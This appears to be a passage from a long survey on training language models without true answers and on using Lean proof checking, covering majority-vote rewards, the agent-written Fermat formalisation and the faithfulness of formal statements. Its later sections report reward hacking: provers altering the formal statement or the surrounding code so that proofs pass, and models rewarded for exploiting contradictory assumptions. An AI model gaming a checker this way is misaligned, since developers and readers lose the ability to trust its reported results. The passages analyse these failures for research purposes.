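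For real majority votes, they add a bonus for rare answers, equal to $c \log(G/N)$ when $N$ of the $G$ answers in a group are the same. Suppose seven of eight answers agree. Those seven get $1 + c\log(8/7)$ each, and the eighth gets $c\log 8$. The eighth gets more if $c\log 7 > 1$, which requires $c$ to be above 0.51. If the program adds the bonus after GRPO has divided by the standard deviation, $c$ has to be two to three times as large.

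Hwang and Hwang tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the most common answer was wrong on half of them. By step 200, the model trained without the bonus had collapsed onto one answer on 66–79% of the problems they tracked. With $c = 0.6$, the figure was at most 2%. With the bonus, at least one of 32 samples had the right answer for 71.0% of problems, compared with 56.1% without it.

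With the bonus, a single answer was right only 36.5% of the time, compared with 48.1% without it. The bonus treats all answers alike, so in the paper's model of one question it never changes which answer is ahead. In the 60/40 example, it would keep the right answer from disappearing but leave the wrong one ahead, so something else has to pick the right one. When a separately trained grader chose among the 32 samples, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it, but 60.3% with samples from the untrained model. On these problems, training on votes gave the grader a worse set of answers to choose from, even with the bonus.

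An outside check can also come earlier. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that checks answers with a tool as part of the vote, so a false answer can lose even if it is the most common one.

### Consistent and false

Logical consistency is a stricter requirement than agreement, but it doesn't guarantee truth either. The statements "whales are fish", "whales are mammals" and "no fish is a mammal" can be answered yes or no in eight combinations, and only "yes, yes, yes" is contradictory. Of the seven consistent combinations, only "no, yes, yes" is entirely true.

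Training that discards contradictory sets of answers makes every remaining set more likely by the same proportion. If a model judges three statements independently and gets each right 90% of the time, the probability of the fully correct set rises from 73% to 79%. At 40% accuracy, it rises from 6.4% to 7.1%, but the set with all three answers wrong is also consistent, and its probability rises from 21.6% to 23.9%. If training then favours the most likely set, this model learns to give consistent answers that are all wrong.

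Philosophers have an older version of this dispute. According to the correspondence theory, a belief is true if it matches the facts. According to the coherence theory, it is true if it belongs to a system of beliefs that fit together. Bertrand Russell objected in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) that more than one system of beliefs can be coherent, since a novelist could invent a past for the world that agrees with everything people now know. Coherence theorists can reply that the system has to include what people observe. For a language model, this requirement amounts to an outside check.

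Consistency can still be good evidence for truth, even if the two are not the same thing. Donald Davidson argued in 1983 that most of anyone's beliefs must be true, so a belief that fits with the rest is probably true too. Defenders of label-free training make a similar argument about models. If a model is sure that no fish is a mammal and that whales are mammals, consistency forces it to give up the idea that whales are fish. True beliefs can correct false ones in this way as long as the true ones are more numerous or more firmly held. If the false beliefs are held more firmly, the model gives up true ones instead.

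Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, give the defenders some support. At each step of a solution, they measured which candidate answer the model gave the highest probability. Correct solutions tended to settle early on their final answer, while wrong ones tended to switch between answers. Llama-3.2-3B scored 51.2% on a maths test after training with a reward based on this pattern, compared with 51.8% after training on true answers. This reward should penalise the first sugar solution whose working leads to 68.4 grams but whose answer is "0". It could no longer do so once every solution ended in "0", because there would be no other answer to compare "0" with. It also wouldn't catch a model that reasons steadily from a false rule to a false answer.

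Rahman and colleagues ran the best test of the defenders' condition by changing what a model knew before the voting began. At first, training on votes helped only Qwen models with extra training in maths, and Llama-3.2-3B didn't improve. They then trained the Llama base model on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text and on worked solutions that showed the reasoning. After that, training on votes improved it substantially. Worked solutions alone helped a little, and final solutions without the reasoning didn't help.

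However, the results fit a narrower condition than holding mostly true beliefs, which is that the model's errors should not have a common cause. A model can be right about nearly everything and still get the 60/40 question wrong, and it can learn from a batch with many wrong votes if the errors are unrelated. Internal Coherence Maximization may depend on a similar condition, since it relies on labels that predict one another, and errors that follow a false rule also predict one another. The theory is unfinished, and as late as November 2026 *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) noted that there was no formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable.

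### An experiment that could settle it

Wilson and colleagues predict that votes will fail where many questions share a misconception. To test this, researchers could build two sets of maths questions on which a model is right 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. The wrong answers would come from unrelated slips in the first set, while in the second they would all follow from one false rule, such as averaging the two speeds of a round trip to get its average speed. Someone who drives out at 30 km/h and back at 60 km/h averages 40 km/h, but the rule gives 45 km/h.

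Each set would make up a quarter of a larger collection, and the model's majority answers to the other questions would be right. The researchers would train four copies of the model on each collection, rewarding one for matching the majority vote, one for logical consistency between related questions, one for matching the true answers and one at random. The random rewards are necessary because some Qwen models improve even with meaningless rewards. The researchers should train all the copies with the same update rule for well over 1,000 steps, and do this in at least two families of models. The main measure would be accuracy on new questions of the same two kinds.

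If Wilson and colleagues' explanation is right, voting will correct many of the unrelated slips but reinforce the false rule. The effect of rewarding logical consistency is harder to predict. The false rule contradicts the definition of average speed as total distance divided by total time, which probably appears many times in the model's training data. A reward for consistency would expose that contradiction, but the model might drop either the rule or the definition.

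## Whether proof checking is needed during training or only afterwards

A proof checker could show that the false rule gives the wrong answer. Given the definition of average speed, Lean accepts a proof that the round trip averages 40 km/h and rejects every attempt to prove that it averages 45. Developers can use such a checker to set the reward during training, as a tool that reports errors while the model works on a problem, or to test the finished result.

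A proof checker can provide a training reward, serve as a tool while the model works on a problem, or help people decide whether to accept the final result. Only the reward changes the model's parameters, so success in one use is weak evidence for another. Most leading systems combine several uses, which makes it easy to credit the wrong one for their results. For example, *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a prover that is rewarded when a proof compiles in Lean, but that also uses Lean's feedback to correct its proofs. Its developers trained it on statements with pass rates between 1/8 and 1/2, which avoids most of the groups in which every attempt fails or every attempt passes.

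Lean served mainly as a final test when Anthropic's model Claude found a new result about the Riemann zeta function in August 2026. Anthropic reports that Claude had other agents review the proofs, look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the work, while Claude and another employee wrote a Lean version.

Whether a checker is needed in training depends partly on how much compute it would save. Suppose a model can prove theorems of a certain kind once in 900 attempts, and training on Lean's results would raise that to once in 30. A developer who uses Lean only afterwards can still get a proof by generating about 900 attempts and keeping one that passes. Training saves about 870 attempts per theorem, so if it uses as much compute as a million attempts, it saves compute overall after about 1,150 theorems. A tool that helps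 the model correct its mistakes also reduces the number of attempts needed, so training would save less.

### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him a year to repair, partly with Richard Taylor. The proof was published in 1995 and is 129 pages long. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a project, funded for five years, to write a proof of the theorem in Lean.

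On 4 September 2026, Anthropic released a complete Lean proof that Claude had written in 11 days. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also leads a group at Columbia University, had set out to see how far Claude could get. Dozens of agents did the work, each a copy of the model that ran programs and handled its own part of the project. In the first attempts, the agents soon lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic switched to a platform called Prove2Me. According to DAPLab (2026), Peng and Shuze Chen built it with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha.

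Prove2Me divides a project into cards. Each card holds one theorem statement and, once Lean has accepted it, a proof. The proof may rely on other cards' statements that nobody has proved yet, and those cards become the next tasks. The cards form a graph that shows every agent what remains to be done. Statements and proofs are in separate files, which makes compiling faster. Each statement has a description in ordinary language so that agents can find and reuse it.

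The agents followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor's 1995 account of Wiles's argument. A counterexample to the theorem would produce an unusual equation, the Frey curve. Wiles's method shows that this curve would have to match a modular form, a highly symmetric kind of function. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet then places the form in a family that has no members, so the counterexample can't exist.

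Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day record of the agents' run, which began on 7 August. By the end of the second day the agents had proved about 2,100 theorems, and by the sixth day more than 10,000. They often overestimated how long a step would take. On the fifth morning, they allowed one to three weeks in their shared plan for the rest of a theorem by Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening. They proved the last open statement at 10 p.m. on 17 August.

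When a lemma is false, Lean rejects each attempted proof without showing that the lemma itself is wrong, so an agent can waste a lot of work on it. Other agents therefore usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma based on a general argument, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case. About an hour and a half before the end, an agent rechecked a different lemma after another agent objected, and found that it had cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation. These checks were informal and fallible, like those made by DeepSeekMath-V2's grader, but a mistake in them could only waste time, because Lean would still keep a false lemma out of the finished proof.

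By the end, the agents had proved about 30,300 theorems and some 533,000 smaller lemmas. The final proof uses 29,511 of the theorems. The code runs to 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib, though about 2.5 million are generated boilerplate. About 7% of the remaining lines come from the failed early attempts.

During the run, people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and no other mathematics or Lean. They occasionally offered encouragement or set priorities, as when Peng wrote, "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". But the agents relied heavily on earlier human work. Mathematicians had found and explained the proof, volunteers had written Mathlib, and 106 files in the finished code were adapted from Buzzard's project and an earlier proof of special cases.

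Because Prove2Me compiles each card separately, it did not check the proof as a whole. One agent advised colleagues to call the theorem "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team then recompiled every card outside the platform and built the whole proof as a single project, which would have failed if any step had been missing. A program called comparator confirmed that the theorem matched a reference statement, and a second, independently written kernel accepted the proof.

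### What Buzzard thinks the proof shows

Buzzard compiled the code and ran comparator on it himself. He writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the theorem from the work, because the Lean version follows the early literature and he was already 99.9% sure the proof was right. He is excited about what it means for formalisation. If AI agents can formalise thousands of pages in 11 days, he expects them to start checking modern research as it appears. They would flag incomplete arguments and reveal which results mathematicians assume in papers only because experts supposedly know them.

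He also says his own project isn't finished. He promised his funders to add basic objects from modern number theory to Mathlib, and to write a document that lets people explore the modern proof, which takes a different route from Anthropic's. Claude's code does neither. When Anthropic asked Claude to compare the two projects, it replied that its files would fail most of Mathlib's mechanical entry rules. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files are word-for-word copies of statements in other proof files.

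Many of the results are also narrower than the theorems they come from. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, had AI agents compare parts of the code with the original papers and found some results that hold only for Frey curves. He did not establish a mathematical error in any of the differences he investigated. The narrower results are enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem but less useful for proving other theorems.

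The model wrote about six billion tokens. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates that this cost \$300,000, based on the public price of a comparable model. That estimate leaves out the text the agents read, the staff and the failed attempts. Buzzard received £1 million for his five years and wonders whether Anthropic spent more. Smaller projects cost far less. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and took three days to formalise a theorem about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes.

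The Fermat proof is evidence for Lean as a tool and as a final test, but not for or against formal rewards during training. Anthropic describes the model as a "general-purpose internal research model". Such a model may well have been trained with rewards for Lean proofs, but Anthropic does not state in either account whether this one was.

The Next Web calls the coordination platform, Prove2Me, the only difference between failure and success, which is probably too strong. The successful run also used a new program for managing the agents, and Anthropic didn't report repeating the run without Prove2Me on the same budget. Still, agents that could already write Lean failed until they had a way to organise the work, so better organisation very likely mattered.

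### A general model with Lean as a tool

Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) report figures for that kind of organisation in *LEAP*. The LEAP program directs a general-purpose model, here Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without training it further. It keeps a graph of statements much like Prove2Me's.

To prove that $n^3 - n$ is divisible by 6, for example, LEAP would first have Gemini write a proof in ordinary language, translate it into Lean and revise it using Lean's error messages. If that failed, Gemini would draft a plan with two lemmas, one for divisibility by 2 and one for divisibility by 3. Lean would check that the theorem follows from the lemmas, which need not be proved yet. A language model would then judge whether the lemmas were easier than the theorem. If so, LEAP would add them to the graph and repeat the process for each one. Once Lean has accepted a lemma's proof, the lemma stays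 in the graph so other parts of the proof can use it.

Kung and colleagues tested LEAP on 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, half basic and half advanced. The systems that use Lean's feedback had two runs at each problem.

| System | Basic | Advanced | All 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 128 separate attempts | 10.0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 128 separate attempts | 20.0% | 3.3% | 11.7% |
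| Numina-Lean-Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.3% | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Aristotle (Harmonic) | 76.7% | 20.0% | 48.3% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.7% | 43.3% | 60.0% |
| LEAP with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 56.7% | 70.0% |

Kung and colleagues describe the improvement as a rise from under 10% to 70%. However, Gemini alone solved seven of the 60 problems (11.7%) when given 128 attempts, while a single attempt succeeded about 2.4% of the time. Neither comparison uses equal compute, because one LEAP run calls the model many times.

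A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of feedback. On the basic problems, Gemini solved 36.6% when it wrote one proof and could revise it up to 20 times using Lean's messages, compared with 20.0% when it wrote 128 separate proofs without feedback. Goedel-Prover-V2, a smaller model trained specifically to write Lean, gained nothing from the same feedback.

Lean's feedback alone was not enough for LEAP to solve the hardest Putnam problem of 2025. When Kung and colleagues removed the step in which a language model judges the lemmas, LEAP failed in all eight runs. In one failure, it rewrote the goal using its definitions, then undid the rewriting and proposed the original goal as a new lemma. Lean accepted this plan because a statement follows from itself. With the step in place, LEAP solved all 12 problems from that year's Putnam in two runs, whereas Gemini alone solved none in 128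 attempts.

LEAP also solved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AlphaProof Nexus, a system that includes a specialised prover, had already solved the same nine, so a general model with Lean as a tool can sometimes replace a specialised one. But Kung and colleagues tried LEAP only on the problems that AlphaProof Nexus had solved, not on the larger set they came from.

These results show that developers can add a great deal of proving ability after training. But Gemini may have learned some of its mathematics from formal rewards, since Google had already trained an earlier version, Gemini Deep Think, with reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data. The choice of model also matters. Numina-Lean-Agent solved 60% of the problems with Claude Opus 4.5 but only 33% with Gemini.

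### Whether skill at formal proofs carries over

If general models can do this well with Lean as a tool, the case for Lean rewards depends more on what else models learn from them. Szegedy and Harmonic's founders expect training on formal proofs to improve reasoning in general, but there is little direct evidence that it does.

Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *MathAdv*, tested several models on three kinds of university mathematics task: proving a theorem in Lean, working out an answer without Lean, and choosing the most useful theorem or idea from a list. One model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, was available at successive stages of its training, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison.

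| Model | Lean proofs | Direct answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, base model | 1.3% | 25.9% | 53.1% |
| After training on example proofs | 9.1% | 32.1% | 32.5% |
| After reinforcement learning with Lean | 11.3% | 37.0% | 33.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 10.6% | 4.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 64.2% | 82.9% |

The direct answers improved at both stages even though the training was aimed at Lean proofs, which gives advocates some support. But the gain from reinforcement learning is small. It amounts to four more correct answers if the test had 81 questions, which would fit the percentages.

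The multiple-choice score fell sharply after training on example proofs and barely recovered. The model may have forgotten mathematics, or it may have become worse at following instructions that don't ask for a proof. Goedel-Prover-SFT scored even lower, at 21.2%, which is about what guessing would produce, given that the published sample question has five options. Yet it proved as many theorems in Lean as GPT-5.4 did without tools, so a model can evidently be good at Lean proofs without being good at answering ordinary questions.

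Formal skill can be narrow even within Lean. Yuan and colleagues had experts rewrite 30 of the problems so that they looked different but needed the same reasoning. Goedel-Prover-V2, the best prover in the main test, solved six problems only in their original form and none only in the rewritten form.

None of this is a controlled test of transfer. Nobody gave a second copy of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 the same amount of training on ordinary-language mathematics, which might have improved its direct answers more. Amit and colleagues' experiment with greatest common divisors was better controlled, but the network trained on answers alone was already almost perfect, so training on proofs could hardly improve accuracy.

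It is also uncertain whether skill at finding final answers carries over to writing proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had models write proofs in a simple logical language that fits in a short prompt. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reportedly scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, got 6% on one of these tasks, while the similar o3 got 22%. Both models are old, but the gap shows that a nearly perfect score for final answers can hide large differences in proof writing. Many models also wrote invalid steps that they correctly rejected when shown them in isolation. A checker used as a tool could catch such errors without any change to the model.

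Some researchers avoid such a large transfer by using Lean to reward ordinary-language work. *JURY-RL* (2026) describes a system that uses the model's votes to choose a candidate answer and Lean to accept or reject it. One program translates the question and candidate answer into a formal statement, a second compares the translation with the original, and a third looks for a proof. With this method, a model could not earn the full reward by answering "0" to every question. *LeanPRM* (2026) applies a related idea to the grader, using Lean to supervise a model that checks each step of an ordinary-language proof. Because these models practise in the language people will use with them, better results would not show that skill at writing Lean carries over.

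### Comparing the uses at equal compute

To separate the effects, researchers could take one pretrained model and a large set of theorems, each stated both in Lean and in ordinary language, and train three copies of the model. The first would write Lean proofs and be rewarded based on whether Lean accepts them. The second would write ordinary-language proofs of the same theorems and be rewarded by a trained grader. The third would continue next-token prediction on mathematical text. Each copy would get the same total amount of computing, including any used for checking and grading. Each would also get the same small amount of general instruction data, so that a drop like the one in multiple choice would be less likely to come from forgetting how to answer questions.

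The researchers would then test every copy both with and without Lean as a tool, again with equal computing per problem. The tests would cover new theorems in Lean, ordinary-language proofs marked by mathematicians who don't know which copy wrote them, science problems, and non-mathematical reasoning, such as applying a set of legal rules to a case. Eighty-one questions would be too few, because if two copies score about 35%, a test needs a little over 700 questions before a five-point gap is twice its standard error. Training runs also vary, so the researchers should repeat each one several times, with models from at least two families.

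If the copy trained with Lean's proof checking wrote better ordinary-language proofs than the copy trained with a grader, that would be good evidence that formal skill carries over. Beating only the copy trained on text would be weaker evidence, because any practice at proving might have the same effect. If the Lean-trained copy did better only on Lean theorems, and the others caught up once they could use Lean as a tool, most developers would have little reason to use the checker during training. A company that needs thousands of Lean proofs might still do so, so that its model needs fewer attempts per proof.

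## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Lean checks a proof against the formal statement it is given, whether developers use it during training or only afterwards. A formal statement can look right, compile without errors and still differ from what its author meant. Lean can't check whether the statement matches that meaning, a property called faithfulness, because the meaning is expressed in ordinary language, not code.

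In a post on Xena, Buzzard gives an example that needs only school arithmetic. With different letters, it is:

```lean
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

This code states a proposition without proving it. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about positive whole numbers, but in Lean the natural numbers `ℕ` include 0. Since $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, the statement is false. Adding the conditions `x > 0` and `y > 0` fixes it. Adding only `x > 0` isn't enough, because $1^3 + 0^3 = 1^3$.

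Lean compiles the false version because a false statement can still be well formed. But it would reject every attempted proof, so a finished proof rules out this kind of mistake. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous, because Lean can still accept a proof. Slides for a course in Hanoi (VIASM, 2026) include a theorem that assumes both that $p = 4$ and that $p$ is prime. No number satisfies both assumptions, so any conclusion follows from them, and Lean accepts the proof.

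### Definitions that few people have read

Anyone who knows Lean can find the mistake in the Fermat example, because the statement uses only basic notions that experts have checked in Mathlib. Other theorems, such as the classification of finite simple groups, need definitions that Mathlib lacks. The classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, including 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no infinite family. Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of it in 2026. The file that contains the statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines define the terms in the statement. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

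He thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. If the code defined one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and Lean would accept no proof of it. But this test catches only errors that make the theorem false. A definition so loose that it let extra groups onto the list would leave the theorem true and make it easier to prove.

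The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a proposed addition to Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures, hasn't had even this test. It comes without a proof, so somebody has to read the more than 10,000 lines of code it relies on.

### Code that proves a different result

Sometimes the formal statement is clear but isn't the paper's main theorem. Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's October release. In about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. A reader who knew only that the paper had Lean code could easily think that Lean had checked the conjecture.

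OpenAI's release of 5 December 2026 has a similar gap, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). Lean accepted a proof that at least one exotic four-sphere exists. Such a space corresponds to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, and a single example disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The six accompanying papers also argue that there are infinitely many exotic four-spheres, but OpenAI explains in its release note that the Lean theorem doesn't cover this claim. The Lean proof also uses a different method from the main paper to distinguish the exotic sphere from the ordinary one.

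### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

A Lean proof can establish the exact theorem in a paper without showing that the paper's argument is correct. There is a dispute over this involving the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that a flow can break down, or "blow up", in finite time when a suitable outside force acts on it. The release included a paper and a Lean proof.

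Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but deny that it shows the paper's proof is correct. They make no claim about whether that proof is correct.

Their argument depends on a distinction between two tasks, both called autoformalisation. In the first, the formal statement is already right, and an AI system uses a written proof as a guide to finding any proof that Lean accepts. Confirming the written argument requires the second task, which is to translate the whole text, with all its definitions, lemmas and arguments, without changing its meaning.

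In one example, ChatGPT was asked to translate into Lean a proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The proof factorised the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong and couldn't prove the theorem anyway, since this expression equals −1 when $x = 0$. ChatGPT found the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, which is a square multiplied by a number that isn't negative, and returned code that compiled. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the original proof is still wrong.

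Bastounis and colleagues found two mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code. One concerns Lemma 8.6 of the paper, about an operation $N^{-1}$ that undoes a derivative in one fixed direction. The lemma bounds the derivatives of the result, up to order $m$, by those of the input $F$ up to order $m+4$:

$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\, \|F\|_{C^{m+4}}$$

The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives of $F$ up to order $m+5$, so it is weaker. The extra derivative comes from a sum over frequencies. Both proofs split $F$ into waves, one for each pair $k$ of whole numbers. If $F$ has $m+4$ bounded derivatives, the size of wave $k$ is at most about $(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)}$. Undoing the derivative can multiply that by about $1+|k|$, and taking $m$ derivatives can multiply it by about $|k|^m$, which leaves at most

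$$(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)} \cdot (1+|k|) \cdot |k|^m \le (1+|k|)^{-3}$$

In two dimensions, the sum of these terms is finite, as the lemma requires. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and sums terms of about $(1+|k|)^{-4}$, and that sum is also finite. The weaker bound was evidently enough, because Lean accepted the proof of the main theorem.

The other mismatch is in a step towards showing that two solutions are the same. The paper bounds the effect of the pressure by the size of the difference between the two velocities. The bound in Lean also depends on how quickly that difference changes from place to place, and it is hard to say which bound is stronger. The paper relies on a theorem from the literature, which the Lean proof avoids by using a version that is easier to prove.

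The criticism is correct but narrow. OpenAI described its code as "formalizations of the results presented in" its papers, which doesn't imply that every lemma was translated. A reader who wants to know whether a forced flow can blow up can rely on the Lean proof, but one who wants to use Lemma 8.6 or learn the argument has to check the paper in the usual way. For this lemma, that mostly means checking the short calculation above.

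A formal statement can also match a problem's text perfectly and still miss its purpose, because a faithful translation keeps any loophole in the wording. De Domenico (2026), in *No, AI hasn’t officially solved Navier–Stokes. Yet*, notes that OpenAI presents the result as settling cases C and D of the official problem, which allow an outside force. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, writes that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole".

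### A theorem about the worst case

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. They imagine a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients and picks one of them, $p_e$. The book defines $n_e$ as the smallest natural number $n$ for which the equation

$$p_e(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$$

has no solution in natural numbers $x_1, \dots, x_k$. It then sets $r_e = 1/(n_e+1)$ and remarks that $(r_e+1)^2 = r_e^2 + 2r_e + 1$.

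The remark is trivial if $r_e$ exists. But if the polynomial is $x_1 + x_2 - n$, every $n$ has a solution, namely $x_1 = n$ and $x_2 = 0$, so neither $n_e$ nor $r_e$ exists. A faithful translator would have to refuse to translate the remark. Lean nevertheless compiles a translation that defines $n_e$ with the library function `sInf`, which returns the smallest number in a set, or 0 if the set is empty. That makes $r_e$ equal to 1, and the remark becomes $4 = 4$.

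To know when to refuse, a translator has to determine whether $n_e$ exists. With nine or more unknowns, a polynomial equation can encode a computer program, so that the equation has a solution for a given $n$ exactly when the program stops on input $n$. The translator then has to determine whether the program runs forever on some input. Alan Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program stops on a given input. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem could not determine, in general, whether a program runs forever on *some* input.

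Bastounis and colleagues construct harder and harder versions of this example by alternating "for every number" with "there is a number". They summarise the result as "harder than any computational problem", where a computational problem is one that a program can solve by taking a finite number of limits. The halting problem needs one limit. A program can first answer that another program runs forever, then change its answer if that program stops. The answer is eventually right, though nobody may know when. They prove that a translator that always gave either a faithful translation or a correct refusal would have to solve problems beyond any fixed number of limits.

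The theorem has little bearing on ordinary mathematics. It doesn't apply to a translator that may answer "I can't tell", or to one that requires a proof that $n_e$ exists before using it. Lean's `Nat.find` function, for example, doesn't compile without such a proof. Authors usually show that an object exists before they work with it, so the translator would usually have an argument to follow. And if human reasoning is no more powerful than a computer's, the theorem applies to people too, yet people have formalised textbooks successfully.

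The default value in the example is a more practical concern. A system that keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it may end up with something like `sInf` when it should have refused. In May 2026, researchers at Meta published Lean versions of large parts of 26 textbooks, with about 45,000 declarations, and relied mainly on AI systems to check them for faithfulness. Hales lists the project among the milestones of autoformalisation, but Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who found serious faults in it. One of them, Jack McCarthy, examined a book in which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalised, and couldn't find one without a fatal error.

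Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, reports a much better experience from that autumn. In two to three weeks, he and his collaborators formalised major theorems about the Navier–Stokes equations and a 145-page paper he co-wrote. Each project took about two days or less. This speed doesn't guarantee that the formal statements are faithful, but mathematicians who formalise their own papers know what the theorems should state and can read the main statements themselves. Buzzard says that a Lean expert can usually tell easily whether a main statement matches the paper, unless it depends on thousands of lines of new definitions.

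### Mistranslated training problems

Developers can't have experts read every problem in a large training set. Harmonic's dataset was too large to formalise by hand, according to *Aristotle* (2025), so the company built a system that translates statements and corrects them using Lean's feedback.

The harm from a bad translation depends on the mistake. If the statement is false, like the version of Fermat's theorem that allows zeros, every attempt at a proof fails and the model learns nothing, so the only harm is wasted computing. AlphaProof avoided some of this waste by also looking for disproofs. If the statement differs from the original but is still true and interesting, the prover still gets useful practice.

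Contradictory assumptions are worse. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a theorem that assumes $p$ is both prime and equal to 4. In seven attempts, the model tries to derive the conclusion in the intended way and fails. In the other, it notices the contradiction and uses it to prove the theorem. That attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. Training then makes the model more likely to search the assumptions for contradictions, which helps mainly on faulty problems.

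Some provers can also cause the mismatch themselves by changing the formal statement while they write a proof. *GAR* (2025) identifies this as a possible source of serious reward hacking and therefore tracks how often it happens. Checking that the statement is unchanged isn't enough if the model can edit the code around it. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a training run in which such a gap caused a sudden jump in the pass rate, and the developers had to repair the reward.

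Mistranslation does the most damage when Lean's verdict determines the reward for an argument in ordinary language. The system in *LeanSide* (2026) translates the steps of students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, so it failed about ten times as often on the incorrect steps, which a checker is supposed to catch. In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose, so that the sizes of two matrices no longer matched. The Lean version couldn't compile with the slip in it, so the system corrected the slip, despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning. If a developer used such a system to set rewards, a model could be rewarded for wrong steps.

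For problems that come with a written proof, Harmonic uses a judge model to predict whether the formal proof matches the written one, and leaves out formal proofs that the model predicts don't match. The training data therefore depends partly on an informal judgement, even though Lean has checked every proof in it.

### How researchers measure faithfulness

One way to check a formal statement is to translate it back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. Notes for a university course, *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, call this a round-trip check. A careful translator of the false Fermat statement would mention that the numbers may be zero, but a careless one might recognise the name `FermatsLastTheorem` and recite the famous theorem, which would hide the mistake. Bastounis and colleagues object that a back-translation needs a faithfulness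 check of its own.

If an expert has already approved one formal version, Lean can help compare another version with it. A program looks for a proof that each statement implies the other. Finding both proofs isn't enough, because any two true theorems trivially imply each other. For example, Lean will accept a proof that "there are infinitely many odd numbers" implies "there are infinitely many primes", even if the proof ignores the first statement and repeats Euclid's argument for the second. A method called BEq therefore also checks that each proof uses the statement it starts from.

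BEq can confirm that two statements are equivalent, but it can't show that they differ. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tried it on 183 pairs of translations that other checks had accepted. BEq confirmed 113 pairs as equivalent and found no proof of equivalence for the other 70, which may or may not have been equivalent.

Language models can judge whether a formal statement matches the original without an approved version to compare it with. The judge in *FaithSieve* (2026) gives separate scores for whether the formal version has the same objects, whether its implications run in the same direction, and whether assumptions and conclusions have kept their roles. A statement needs a high average to be accepted, and each critical score must also exceed the threshold. This makes sense because one reversed implication can make an otherwise perfect translation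 wrong.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge translations of 227 statements from university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and both judges gave it at least 9 out of 10. To test this rule, they had three people review a sample of 59 translations without seeing the judges' grades. The rule's results matched the majority opinion of the reviewers on 54 of them. The majority considered 44 of the 46 accepted translations faithful, as well as three of the 13 rejected ones. The reviewers also often disagreed with each other, with agreement between pairs ranging from 76% to 91%.

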